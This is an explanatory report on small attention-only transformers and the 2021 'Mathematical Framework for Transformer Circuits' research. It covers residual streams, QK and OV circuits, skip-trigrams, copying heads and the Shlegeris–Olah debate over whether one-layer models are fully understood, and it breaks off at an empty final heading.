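# Small attention-only transformers as a starting point for interpretability

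## What is an attention-only transformer, and what was the bet?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It alternates attention layers, which carry information from one place in a text to another, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each place on its own. An attention-only transformer is a language model trained without any MLP layers. Researchers train these models to study them, because they are simple enough to analyze piece by piece.

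In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed attention-only transformers with zero, one and two layers. Chris Olah led the team, which worked at the AI company Anthropic and included Catherine Olsson. The team hoped that the simple mechanisms they found would also appear in full-sized language models, and they conceded that their lack of progress on MLP layers was "a major weakness" of the work.

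### One sentence through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. Its encoder processed the source sentence, and its decoder produced the translation one symbol at a time. Language models such as GPT-3 keep only the decoder, whose single task is to assign a probability to every item that could come next, given the text so far. Despite the paper's title, the original transformer also contained MLP layers, under the name "position-wise feed-forward networks". It dispensed with recurrence and convolution, which earlier networks used to relate one part of a sequence to another.

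Suppose a model has received the words "A report about the Impressionists" and must predict the next one. The last word is a plural noun, so on its own it suggests "have". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this example in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* to ask why a model predicts "has" instead.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Elhage and colleagues had about 50,000 entries. A rare word such as "Impressionists" might well be split into several tokens, but for simplicity we treat each of the five words as one token. The embedding matrix, $W_E$, holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vectors for these five. The vectors don't encode word order, so the model also needs information about position. Vaswani and colleagues added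 this information to the embeddings, while Elhage and colleagues added it only where attention heads compare positions.

Each of the five vectors starts a running sum. Every later layer takes the current sum as input, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Every layer receives the output of earlier layers through the stream, which does no processing itself. Each token position has its own stream, so the example has five.

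An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel. In the example, the stream at the last position begins with the vector for "Impressionists", but the verb has to agree with the singular subject, "report", three places earlier. Only an attention head can move the information that the subject is singular to the last position, and it does so in two stages.

To determine where to attend, the head multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to produce a query. It also multiplies the vector at each position up to and including the current one by a matrix $W_K$ to produce keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Later positions get no weight, because otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

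The head then moves information. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix $W_V$, averages the results using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the outcome to the stream at the present position. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the output of the head at position $i$ is

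$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

A head that put most of its weight on "report" could in this way carry the information "singular subject" to the last position. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model does this. The formula does show that the two stages are separable, a point Elhage and colleagues emphasized. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the weights $A_{ij}$, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what effect attending to a token has. They also pointed out that the output of an attention layer is the sum of the outputs of its heads. Vaswani and colleagues had written the same calculation as one large matrix multiplication over all the heads, which computers handle faster but which makes it harder to see that each head contributes separately.

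After the attention layer comes the MLP layer. It works on one position at a time, and it applies the same weights at every position. It multiplies the vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_I$ to get a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear activation function, and multiplies the list by a second matrix to bring it back to the original length:

$$m(x)_i = W_O^{m}\, \mathrm{GeLU}(W_I\, x_i).$$

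The entries of the long list are the layer's neurons. GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, a simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, and their MLP layer expanded vectors of 512 numbers to 2,048. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives this fourfold expansion as typical. In the example, an MLP layer at the last position can combine "singular subject" with whatever else is in the stream there, but it cannot fetch anything from "report" because it has no access to other positions.

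After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. This gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, the logit for "has" is higher than the logit for "have". Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, which Ferrando and colleagues write with one term for the original embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP layer. A researcher can therefore measure how much a single head directly raised the logit for "has" relative to the logit for "have".

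Removing the MLP layers from a transformer leaves only attention heads, which move information, between the embedding and the unembedding. Once the attention weights are fixed, the rest of the calculation is multiplication and addition, with no nonlinear function acting on the content at a single position. Transformers also rescale their vectors before each layer, a step called layer normalization, but Elhage and colleagues set this aside in their equations.

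### The terms of reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the detailed computations inside a neural network. Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In the example above, a mechanistic account would identify which weights carry the information from "report" and how they turn it into a higher logit for "has". Reporting that the model usually gets the verb right, or even that it gives weight to the word "report", only describes its behaviour.

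The idea of a circuit came from earlier research on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and defined a circuit as a part of the network made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. One circuit in InceptionV1 combines detectors for wheels and windows into a detector for cars. In a language model, a circuit can also include attention heads, so the term covers any set of components and connecting weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. A motif is a simple pattern of computation that recurs across different models. The best-known candidate from the 2021 work is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

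An attention-only transformer is trained from the start without MLP layers, so its heads learn to predict text without them. This differs from ablation, the usual check on whether a component matters. In ablation, a researcher removes a component from a trained model, most simply by multiplying its output by zero, or replaces its output with something else, and then measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

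In-context learning has two meanings. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used the term for GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input, with no change to its weights. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), uses the term more broadly, for any improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. This includes improvements that don't involve learning a task, such as predicting an unusual surname more easily on page three because it appeared on page one. Here the term has the broader meaning unless otherwise stated.

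### The models of December 2021

Elhage and colleagues contrasted their models with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI had presented the year before. GPT-3 has 96 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The small models had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

| | Attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues (typical) | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 0, 1 or 2 | 96 |
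| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 96 |
| Attention heads in total | at most 24 | 9,216 |
| Length of each residual stream vector | 768 | 12,288 |
| Neurons per MLP layer | no MLP layers | 49,152 |
| Longest text, in tokens | 2,048 | 2,048 |

The number of heads perhaps matters most in practice. One person can inspect 24 heads in a few days and draw every connection between first-layer and second-layer heads on a single page. Neither is feasible by hand with 9,216 heads. In other respects, the small models were more realistic than their size suggests. They learned from real text, had a vocabulary of ordinary size, and could take in passages as long as GPT-3 could.

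### Three claims in one bet

The stated aim of the work was to discover "simple algorithmic patterns, motifs, or frameworks" that researchers could afterwards apply to larger and more complex models. Elhage and colleagues did not break this hope down into separate propositions. The following division is this report's own:

1. Small attention-only transformers can be understood.
2. What researchers find in them recurs in large models.
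3. Researchers can study attention first without misleading themselves about the whole.

Some of the claims could be true while others are false. The small models might be perfectly intelligible but so unlike other models that studying them would teach us little about anything else. Or their mechanisms might recur faithfully in large models but account for so little of what those models do that they would mislead anyone who started from them.

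Whether the small models can be understood depends on what counts as understanding. A printout of every weight completely describes a model but does not explain how it works. A reasonable test is whether a researcher can predict from the weights what the model will do with text it has not yet processed, and identify which parts are responsible. This test leaves open whether the explanation must be short enough for a person to keep in mind.

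The claim about recurrence had a precedent in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called this universality and labelled it speculative. Part of their evidence was that they had found curve-detecting neurons in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. The 2021 claim is stronger in one respect, because universality compares complete, working networks with one another, while here one side of the comparison lacks an entire type of layer. But Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that experiments on large models had informed their framework, and they reported that they had already noticed similar heads in such models, although they left the evidence for the follow-up paper. The main open questions were therefore how much would recur, and whether a head that looked the same in a large model also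 worked by the same mechanism and mattered as much.

The claim that attention can safely be studied first is the hardest to pin down, because the resulting picture could be distorted as well as incomplete. Nobody disputed that it would be incomplete, since Elhage and colleagues put the MLP layers at two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It could be distorted because heads that learn without MLP layers may take on work that MLP layers would otherwise do, and so behave unlike heads in a normal model. In a normal model, a head may also act mostly on information that MLP layers have put into the residual stream, and an analysis that traces heads straight back to the input tokens would then miss most of what the head responds to. The architecture gives some reason to worry less, because adding MLP layers does not cut any of the connections between heads. Heads still add their outputs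 to the same stream, and one head can still use what another has put there. Circuits made only of heads are therefore possible in a full transformer, but this does not show how many of them training produces or how much of the model's behaviour they explain.

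## Why did the researchers start small and leave out the MLP layers?

Making the models small and removing their MLP layers were separate decisions, since a one-layer transformer can have an MLP layer and a researcher could train a 96-layer one without any. Elhage and colleagues gave reasons for both, and their reasons for starting small are stronger.

### The case for small models

Because of the "incredible complexity and size of modern language models", the researchers had found it most fruitful to start with the simplest possible models and work up.

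Large models have too many routes from input to output to examine one by one. In each attention layer, information can pass through one head or skip the layer, so a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 13 × 13 = 169 routes. In GPT-3, the heads alone create $97^{96}$ routes, a number with 191 digits. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023), Neel Nanda, the second author of the 2021 paper, called the full list of routes a "godawful combinatorial explosion" and said that researchers should look for the few routes that matter. In a small model, they can also measure how much the remaining routes contribute together.

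The team hoped to carry both motifs and frameworks over from small models to large ones. A framework is a way of dividing a model into parts, such as separating where a head attends from what it does with the information there. Nanda told Filan that he considered the framework the main achievement and the circuits in the toy models secondary. He argued that people need to know what a network's parts are, and which ways of dividing it are principled, before they can reverse-engineer it.

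The framework rests on algebra that holds for any attention head, in a model of any size, with or without MLP layers, so it didn't strictly depend on the toy models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had studied toy models only "to illustrate and support our theory". The algebra might prove less useful in a model with thousands of heads, but it would still hold. The motifs, however, might not carry over, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a large model will learn the same ones.

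### What the vision research had not covered

In the earlier circuits research, Olah and his colleagues studied a complete working network, InceptionV1, without simplifying it. Elhage and colleagues wanted to do something similar for language models, but they concluded that they had to rethink the approach significantly because attention heads were unlike anything in InceptionV1.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron takes its input from a fixed neighbourhood in the layer below. The weights between two types of neuron form a small grid, with one entry for each relative position. If both types detect curves, a researcher can see from the grid that a curve in one place excites the detector for a curve further along the same line. In a transformer, the connections between positions depend on the text. A head may link the third word to the fortieth in one passage and ignore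 it in the next. Nanda told Filan that convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that nearby things matter, while transformers use some of their parameters to work out what is relevant.

The arithmetic is also different. A neuron in InceptionV1 adds up weighted inputs before applying its activation function. The score that an attention head gives to a pair of positions multiplies two inputs together:

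$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j .$$

Doubling both vectors quadruples the attention score. To explain why a head attends where it does, a researcher therefore has to consider pairs of inputs, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to.

The residual stream caused a further difficulty. In a vision network, researchers could examine what each neuron responded to, but they had no reason to expect each number in the residual stream to mean something by itself. If someone rotated the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, all the numbers would change but the model's predictions would stay the same. However, because layers only add to the stream, a researcher can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer to see how strongly the two are connected. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual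 weights.

The researchers said that considering attention heads in isolation allowed an "especially elegant treatment". With the attention weights held fixed, an attention layer is linear, so its response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each. This lets researchers divide the output into separate contributions. MLP layers don't allow this. Suppose a neuron with the ReLU activation function receives 3 from one head and −2 from another. It outputs 1, but the two inputs would separately produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The GeLU function in the MLP layers of modern transformers causes the same problem, so researchers can't divide the output this way across an MLP layer.

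This is a good reason to analyze attention separately, but a weaker reason to train models without MLP layers. According to Elhage and colleagues, normal transformers contain many circuits that rely mainly on attention heads, and some of these seemed very important. Researchers could have studied those circuits in normal transformers, though the mathematics would have been messier.

### A reason of convenience

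The team also left out MLP layers because they had "simply had much less success" in understanding them. They wrote in an appendix that they had focused on attention heads because they got "a lot more early traction" there. This was a reason of convenience, based on where the researchers had made progress and not on how much MLP layers contribute to a model's behaviour. The team called the omission a major weakness and planned to address it. In a comment added in February 2023, fourteen months after publication, Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's "biggest weakness".

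The difficulty was surprising, because MLP layers are the part of a transformer that most resembles InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues expected to approach them in the same way, by working out what each neuron represents, how the model computes it and what later layers do with it. They even had theoretical grounds for optimism:

- The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage the model to give each feature a neuron of its own.
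- The neurons in an MLP layer far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so there is more room for features.
- Information can bypass the neurons by staying in the residual stream, so the neurons don't have to carry everything.

The team struggled to form hypotheses about what the neurons did, perhaps because each one helped represent several features. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

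Filan asked Nanda why the paper had left out MLP layers when other researchers had already proposed an explanation of them. They had suggested that an MLP layer works like a lookup table, recognizing a stored pattern and adding a stored response to the stream. Nanda suspected that this was true of some neurons but missed much of the internal processing that most of them do. He also said that the purpose of the paper was to understand attention, and that "MLPs are really hard." Both reasons may be accurate, but the difficulty of MLPs fits better with the paper's description of the omission as a weakness.

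### The minor simplifications

Elhage and colleagues also made several changes they considered more superficial. Two of these simplified the equations by ignoring biases and layer normalization, but the trained models still applied layer normalization.

A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result whatever the input. Ignoring biases loses nothing in principle, because a model can store them as ordinary weights attached to an extra dimension that always equals one:

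$$Wx + b = \begin{pmatrix} W & b \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In an attention-only model, moreover, most biases end up doing no more than raising or lowering the logits by fixed amounts.

Layer normalization is harder to dismiss. It transforms a vector $x$ into

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. The symbol $\odot$ means that corresponding entries are multiplied. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$ work in the same way for every input, so researchers can fold these steps into the neighbouring weights. Only the division by $\sigma$ varies with the input. It scales the whole vector up or down without changing its direction, and this scaling carries through any later matrix multiplication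 unchanged.

The team acknowledged that the approximation makes it hard to compare how much routes through different sets of layers matter, because each route is rescaled differently. They suggested that it might be worth training future models with batch normalization instead. Batch normalization uses fixed averages after training, so researchers can fold it into the weights completely.

The treatment of position may have mattered more. Researchers used several methods to tell a model about word order, and the team left the subject out of most equations to keep them simple. Their models kept position information out of the residual stream. In the original transformer, the stream contains this information, so heads can also move it around and calculate with it. Elhage and colleagues noted that this allows a second way of building induction heads, which their own models could not use. An induction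 head in another model could therefore behave just like theirs but work by a different mechanism. Nanda later mentioned position handling to Filan as one possible reason two-layer models trained by different researchers might not contain quite the same circuits.

### Were induction heads a prediction or an explanation?

The team published its results on small models first, but it acknowledged that experiments on large models had informed the framework. The paper's statement of author contributions gives some details. Part of the inspiration for describing the residual stream as a communication channel came from Nelson Elhage, who found neurons that seemed to clear out information left there by earlier layers. Attention-only transformers have no such neurons, so he must have found them in models with MLP layers. Catherine Olsson had characterized dozens of neurons and attention heads, which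 also shaped the team's thinking. Elhage created the attention-only models specially for the paper, and the team's analysis of them drew heavily on previous experiments. At least some of the ideas therefore came from ordinary transformers, and the team then used simpler models to present them clearly.

Induction heads are stronger evidence if the researchers found them in small models before looking for them in large ones, because finding them there confirmed a prediction that could have failed. If the researchers noticed the heads in large models first, the small models helped explain something they had already seen, so the match is unsurprising.

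The evidence suggests that induction heads were first found in small models, but it isn't conclusive. The 2021 author statement credits Olah with discovering induction heads without naming the model he was studying. A few months later, Olsson and colleagues wrote that the earlier paper had "discovered a special kind of attention head" in two-layer attention-only models. This is the clearest statement available, but it summarizes the paper and may not be meant as a history of the research. Their own author statement adds that Olah first discovered the "induction bump" in a two-layer model. The bump is a visible irregularity in the curve of a model's prediction error during training, and it appears at about the time induction heads form. Olah could have found it before or after the heads.

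Later accounts add little. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a research group, state that Olah first discovered "this phenomenon" in a two-layer model, but the notes may mix up the heads and the bump. Quanta Magazine (2022) described the discovery as the result of moving from one layer to two, which is also the order the paper follows. Nanda told Filan that the team found the circuit in two-layer attention-only models and then in every transformer they examined. But he joined Anthropic after the discovery and said he could not speak to its history.

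The team had already seen induction heads in larger models by December 2021, and one of the paper's examples comes from "a larger model with more sophisticated induction heads". The claim that these heads recur was therefore partly a report of what the team had seen, and was a prediction only for models that nobody had yet checked.

### Nanda's case for toy language models

In December 2022, after leaving Anthropic, Nanda published a more general defence of toy language models, by which he meant very small transformers trained in the same way as large ones. Such models are easier to analyse because researchers know what the input and output tokens mean, and there is less room for complexity to build up between them. He agreed that the goal is to understand real models and that interpreting toy models is no use in itself, but he thought they could help in two ways.

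One reason he gave for studying small models was that they might reveal circuits that recur in larger models, along with signs that make those circuits easier to find. This depends on whether different models learn the same solutions or each learn their own. His main example of a shared solution was induction heads. He added that knowing about them had already helped researchers untangle a more complicated circuit, which a larger model uses to identify which of two people named in a sentence is receiving something.

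Working on toy models also gave researchers practice, through which they could learn which concepts, tools and techniques are useful for reverse engineering, and where they fail. Nanda was less confident about this benefit. The 2021 research had greatly clarified his own understanding of attention, and he thought its main ideas held up in other models. But he warned that toy models could mislead, and that some techniques that work well on them seem to work less well elsewhere. In his interview with Filan, he said some of the paper's techniques had not turned out to be especially useful or scalable.

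Neither argument requires leaving out the MLP layers. Nanda released twelve toy models alongside his defence, each with one to four layers. Four were attention-only, and the other eight had MLP layers with one of two activation functions. He especially wanted others to study the neurons in these models, because he knew of no published example of a fully understood transformer neuron.

Overall, Nanda guessed that the lessons from toy models generalize well enough to justify a significant amount of research, provided that researchers carefully test how far they do. When Filan asked him whether findings from small models would hold in much larger ones, Nanda said he was confused about this too. He considered it an empirical question without much data yet, and the main evidence he could offer was the recurrence of induction heads.

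## What do zero- and one-layer models compute, and are they fully understood?

A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one. Adding one attention layer lets earlier tokens affect the prediction too. To find out what these models compute, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices together until every number in the result corresponded to tokens. They then asked whether this meant they fully understood the models.

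### The zero-layer model

With no layers between the embedding and the unembedding, the entire model is a single matrix product:

$$T = W_U W_E .$$

The matrix $T$ has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in the column for "Barack" and the row for "Obama" is the logit for "Obama" when the current token is "Barack". Earlier tokens have no effect on this logit.

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. A zero-layer model does best when its probabilities match how often each token follows another in the training text. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, they should equal the logarithms of these bigram frequencies, up to a constant for each first token. In a made-up example where "Obama" follows "Barack" 90% of the time and "Hussein" follows it 3% of the time, the two logits should differ by $\ln 30$, or about 3.4. The model can only approximate the full table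 of logits, because the table has 50,000 columns while the vectors that produce it have a length of 768.

The name "unembedding" might suggest that $W_U$ reverses $W_E$. If it did, the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

The product $W_U W_E$ also appears in the equations for every larger transformer, where it describes the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Other parts of a larger model also help predict bigrams, so the direct path covers the bigram statistics they miss. According to Elhage and colleagues, these often include pairs that general grammatical rules don't explain, such as "Barack Obama".

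### Path expansion

After one attention layer, the residual stream is the original embedding plus one term per head, and the unembedding multiplies this sum. Multiplying out the brackets turns the model from a product of layers into a sum of paths, each running from input tokens to logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 paths, the direct path and one through each head.

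Let $t_j$ be a column of zeros with a single 1 in the row for the token at position $j$, so that $W_E\, t_j$ is that token's embedding. The logits at position $i$ are then

$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; \big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\, t_j .$$

The direct path comes first and is the same product as in the zero-layer model. Each head $h$ then contributes a weighted sum over the tokens up to and including the present one. Leaving out position, the head's attention weights are

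$$A^h_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j \Big( t_i^{\top}\, \big(W_E^{\top} W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h W_E\big)\, t_j \Big).$$

The bracketed terms in these two equations are the head's two circuits. The QK circuit, $W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_E$, scores every pair of tokens by how strongly one attracts attention from the other. The OV circuit, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, describes how attending to each token affects the logit of every possible next token. Both are square tables with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, so they are much easier to read than the original weights, which refer to directions in the residual stream.

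To justify treating the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same text. The first run records how much attention each head gives to each position, and the second forces every head to use the recorded weights. With attention fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and each token adds its own column of the OV circuit, multiplied by a fixed weight. The QK circuit matters only in the first run, where it determines the weights.

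Freezing the attention patterns therefore explains what a head does with the tokens it attends to, but not why it attends to them. The attention weights would generally change with the text.

### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

A head's effect on a prediction involves three tokens: an earlier token that it attends to, the current token, and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a skip-trigram and write it "A… BC", because any number of tokens can separate A from B. They describe a one-layer model as a bigram table and a skip-trigram table for each head.

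Many of the skip-trigrams found reflect how the model splits text into tokens. The vocabulary contains " Ralph", with a space in front, as a single token. At the start of a paragraph there is no space, so the name splits into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", some heads attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit for "alph". Other skip-trigrams take some outside knowledge to interpret. For example, one continues "K" with "nes" when "Israel" appears earlier, because the Israeli parliament is called the Knesset. A few heads respond mostly to position, including one that attends to the current or previous token almost regardless of what it is.

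Splitting a head into two circuits limits what the head can compute. The QK circuit links the earlier token to the present one, and the OV circuit links the earlier token to the next one, but no table in the head links all three. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay".

To see how the problem arises, suppose that attending to "keep" adds 4 times the attention weight to the logit for "mind" and 3 times the attention weight to the logit for "bay". Suppose also that the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.6 when the current token is "in" and 0.5 when it is "at".

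| Text so far (invented numbers) | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.6 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| keep … at | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

The head correctly raises "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Changing the attention weights cannot fix this, because each weight multiplies a whole row, so "mind" and "bay" stay in the same 4:3 ratio. If the head stopped attending to "keep" from "in", it would also lose "keep in mind". Removing the effect of "keep" on "bay" would also lose "keep at bay".

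The rest of the model can partly compensate. The direct path could lower the logit for "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text, including ones about ships. Two heads could also divide the work, with one handling "in mind" and the other "at bay", but a model with 12 heads doesn't have enough heads to give each idiom its own. Elhage and colleagues thought the arrangement was probably a good tradeoff for the model overall, though still a bug in some sense. They often found such bugs in the expanded weights but did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions.

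The bugs are still good evidence for the method. Using the two circuits, we can predict from the weights that the model will favour "keep in bay", an error that would be hard to explain from its output alone.

### Most heads copy

The most common behaviour in the one-layer models was copying. When a copying head attends to a token, its OV circuit raises the logit for that token and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. Its QK circuit directs attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. The head therefore repeats earlier tokens, mostly where bigram statistics make them plausible. Elhage and colleagues regarded this as a very primitive form of in-context learning.

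*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* uses eigenvalues to detect copying, which avoids the need to read each table. Let $M$ be a head's OV circuit. If a combination of tokens $v$ satisfies $Mv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda$ positive, then attending to that combination raises its own logits. The combination might be all plural words, or one word with and without a capital letter. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is probably copying.

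Each head passes information through vectors of only 64 numbers, so its OV circuit has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. These are also the eigenvalues of a 64 × 64 matrix, so they are far easier to compute than they would be from a matrix with 50,000 rows.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying, and inspection of the tables agreed. But the team warned that the test is not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat. A small invented example with a vocabulary of two tokens shows how:

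$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix that maps attended tokens to output logits can have only positive eigenvalues and still not copy every token. In a two-token example with eigenvalues 1 and 2, attending to token 1 lowers the logit for token 1 by 1 and raises the logit for token 2 by 2, while attending to token 2 raises its own logit by 4. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is 3, so this matrix copies on average but not for every token.

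Elhage and colleagues considered other measures of copying, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These also pointed to copying, but none seemed fully reliable, partly because it is hard to decide what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the tokens themselves. Such a head could help a model choose "has" after "A report about the Impressionists".

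### How Elhage and colleagues answered the question

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded table has 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads has 25 tables, two per head plus one for the direct path, for a total of 62.5 billion entries. The model has only about 79 million weights, so its readable form is nearly 800 times larger. Elhage and colleagues compared the model to a compressed Chinese room, and its expanded weights to "a giant pile of cards". In the Chinese room thought experiment, someone answers questions by looking up replies without understanding them.

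Size was one obstacle, but the entries are also hard to interpret. An entry close to zero doesn't show that a skip-trigram is absent, because another head may already implement it. There is also no clear way to compare QK scores for different present tokens, because only the differences between scores for the same present token affect attention.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that whether the one-layer model is fully understood depends on what "fully" means. It compares this understanding to understanding a giant linear regression or knowing how to query a large database. According to the paper, no "algorithmic mystery" remains, but "there's far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". The paper expresses hope that some way of compressing the tables would help, but says there is no clear right answer yet.

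This position is reasonable if the tables determine what the model does. In one sense they must, since the equations above use only the tables, position, and the rescaling done by layer normalization. It is harder to say whether someone can read a single entry and know what it contributes.

### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot handle

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that one-layer models are not fully understood. He accepted the bigram account of the zero-layer model but objected to the claim that a one-layer model is a collection of bigrams and skip-trigrams. His counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. A model reads the first three letters and must predict whether the last is T or F.

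The first two letters determine the last one only in combination. Half of the strings that begin with A end in T, and so do half of those that begin with B. The same is true of strings with C or D in second place, so neither letter alone helps predict the last one.

Skip-trigrams can't use the combination, because each one makes a separate contribution that the model adds to the others. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts by which A, B, C and D raise the logit for T relative to F when the present token is Q, and let $q$ be the contribution of Q itself. Getting all four strings right requires

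$$a + c + q > 0, \qquad b + d + q > 0, \qquad a + d + q < 0, \qquad b + c + q < 0 .$$

Adding the two conditions for strings ending in T gives $a+b+c+d+2q > 0$, and adding the two for strings ending in F gives $a+b+c+d+2q < 0$. These can't both be true, so no set of skip-trigrams can solve the task, even if the contributions can depend on position.

One attention layer with two heads can predict T when A appears with C or B with D, and F when A appears with D or B with C. At Q, head 1 gives B an enormous positive attention score, C and D a score of zero, and A and Q an enormous negative score. If B is present, it gets all of head 1's attention, and the head's OV circuit outputs nothing for B. If A is present instead, head 1 attends to C or D and raises the logit of T for C or F for D. Head 2 reverses the roles of A and B. If A is present, it gets all of head 2's attention and produces no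 output. If B is present, head 2 attends to C or D and raises the logit of F for C or T for D.

| Letters read | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 raises | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | C | T | A | nothing |
| A D Q | D | F | A | nothing |
| B C Q | B | nothing | C | F |
| B D Q | B | nothing | D | T |

This works because attention weights add up to one, so a token that attracts more attention leaves less for the others. B can therefore switch off head 1 without contributing anything to the logits. A researcher reading the skip-trigrams one at a time would miss this. "C… QT" appears in head 1 and "C… QF" in head 2, so C seems to raise the logits of T and F equally, while A and B seem to do nothing. Freezing the attention patterns doesn't help either, because the frozen weights already include the effect of tokens competing for attention.

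Shlegeris thought something similar could happen in a language model. A head might suggest related nouns in news articles but be useless in computer code. The model could turn the head off in code by having it attend strongly to programming keywords and write nothing when it does. Someone who read only the largest OV entries would not notice this. The same competition for attention allows a head to weaken a pattern with distance, or to determine whether a word that appears twice counts for more than one that appears once.

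He concluded that Elhage and colleagues had not put every parameter into an understandable form. To him, understanding a parameter means being able to tell its role without consulting the other parameters or the training data, which is impossible in his example. In an informal investigation, bigrams and skip-trigrams described a real one-layer language model somewhat but not excellently. He said he did not know whether the approximation was useful in practice.

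Chris Olah replied that he saw the example as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared attention scores to the binding affinities of proteins. One protein may tend to bind strongly to another, but a third that binds more strongly can block it. The affinity is still real, but a biologist has to consider what else is present. Olah said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realized this could produce the behaviour in the example. He also explained that "independent" in the paper referred to separate heads, not to skip-trigrams within a head.

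Shlegeris and Olah largely agreed about the mathematics. The original paper had mentioned in passing that softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the available tokens. Shlegeris showed that this dependence matters, and that skip-trigrams alone do not describe everything a one-layer model can compute. In his reply, Olah kept the skip-trigram as a unit of description, provided that researchers also track which skip-trigrams block others. Anthropic researchers continued to use the term, and a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes heads that each implement a specific skip-trigram.

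They differed more over the role of data. Shlegeris doubted that researchers would ever understand models without referring to their training text. Olah agreed that researchers should use such text, but he wanted to know how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, so he worried about explanations that hold only for familiar ones. The table entry for "keep… in bay" illustrates his point. It is a bug only by the standards of ordinary English, but it affects the model's behaviour on any text.

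### One layer and two names

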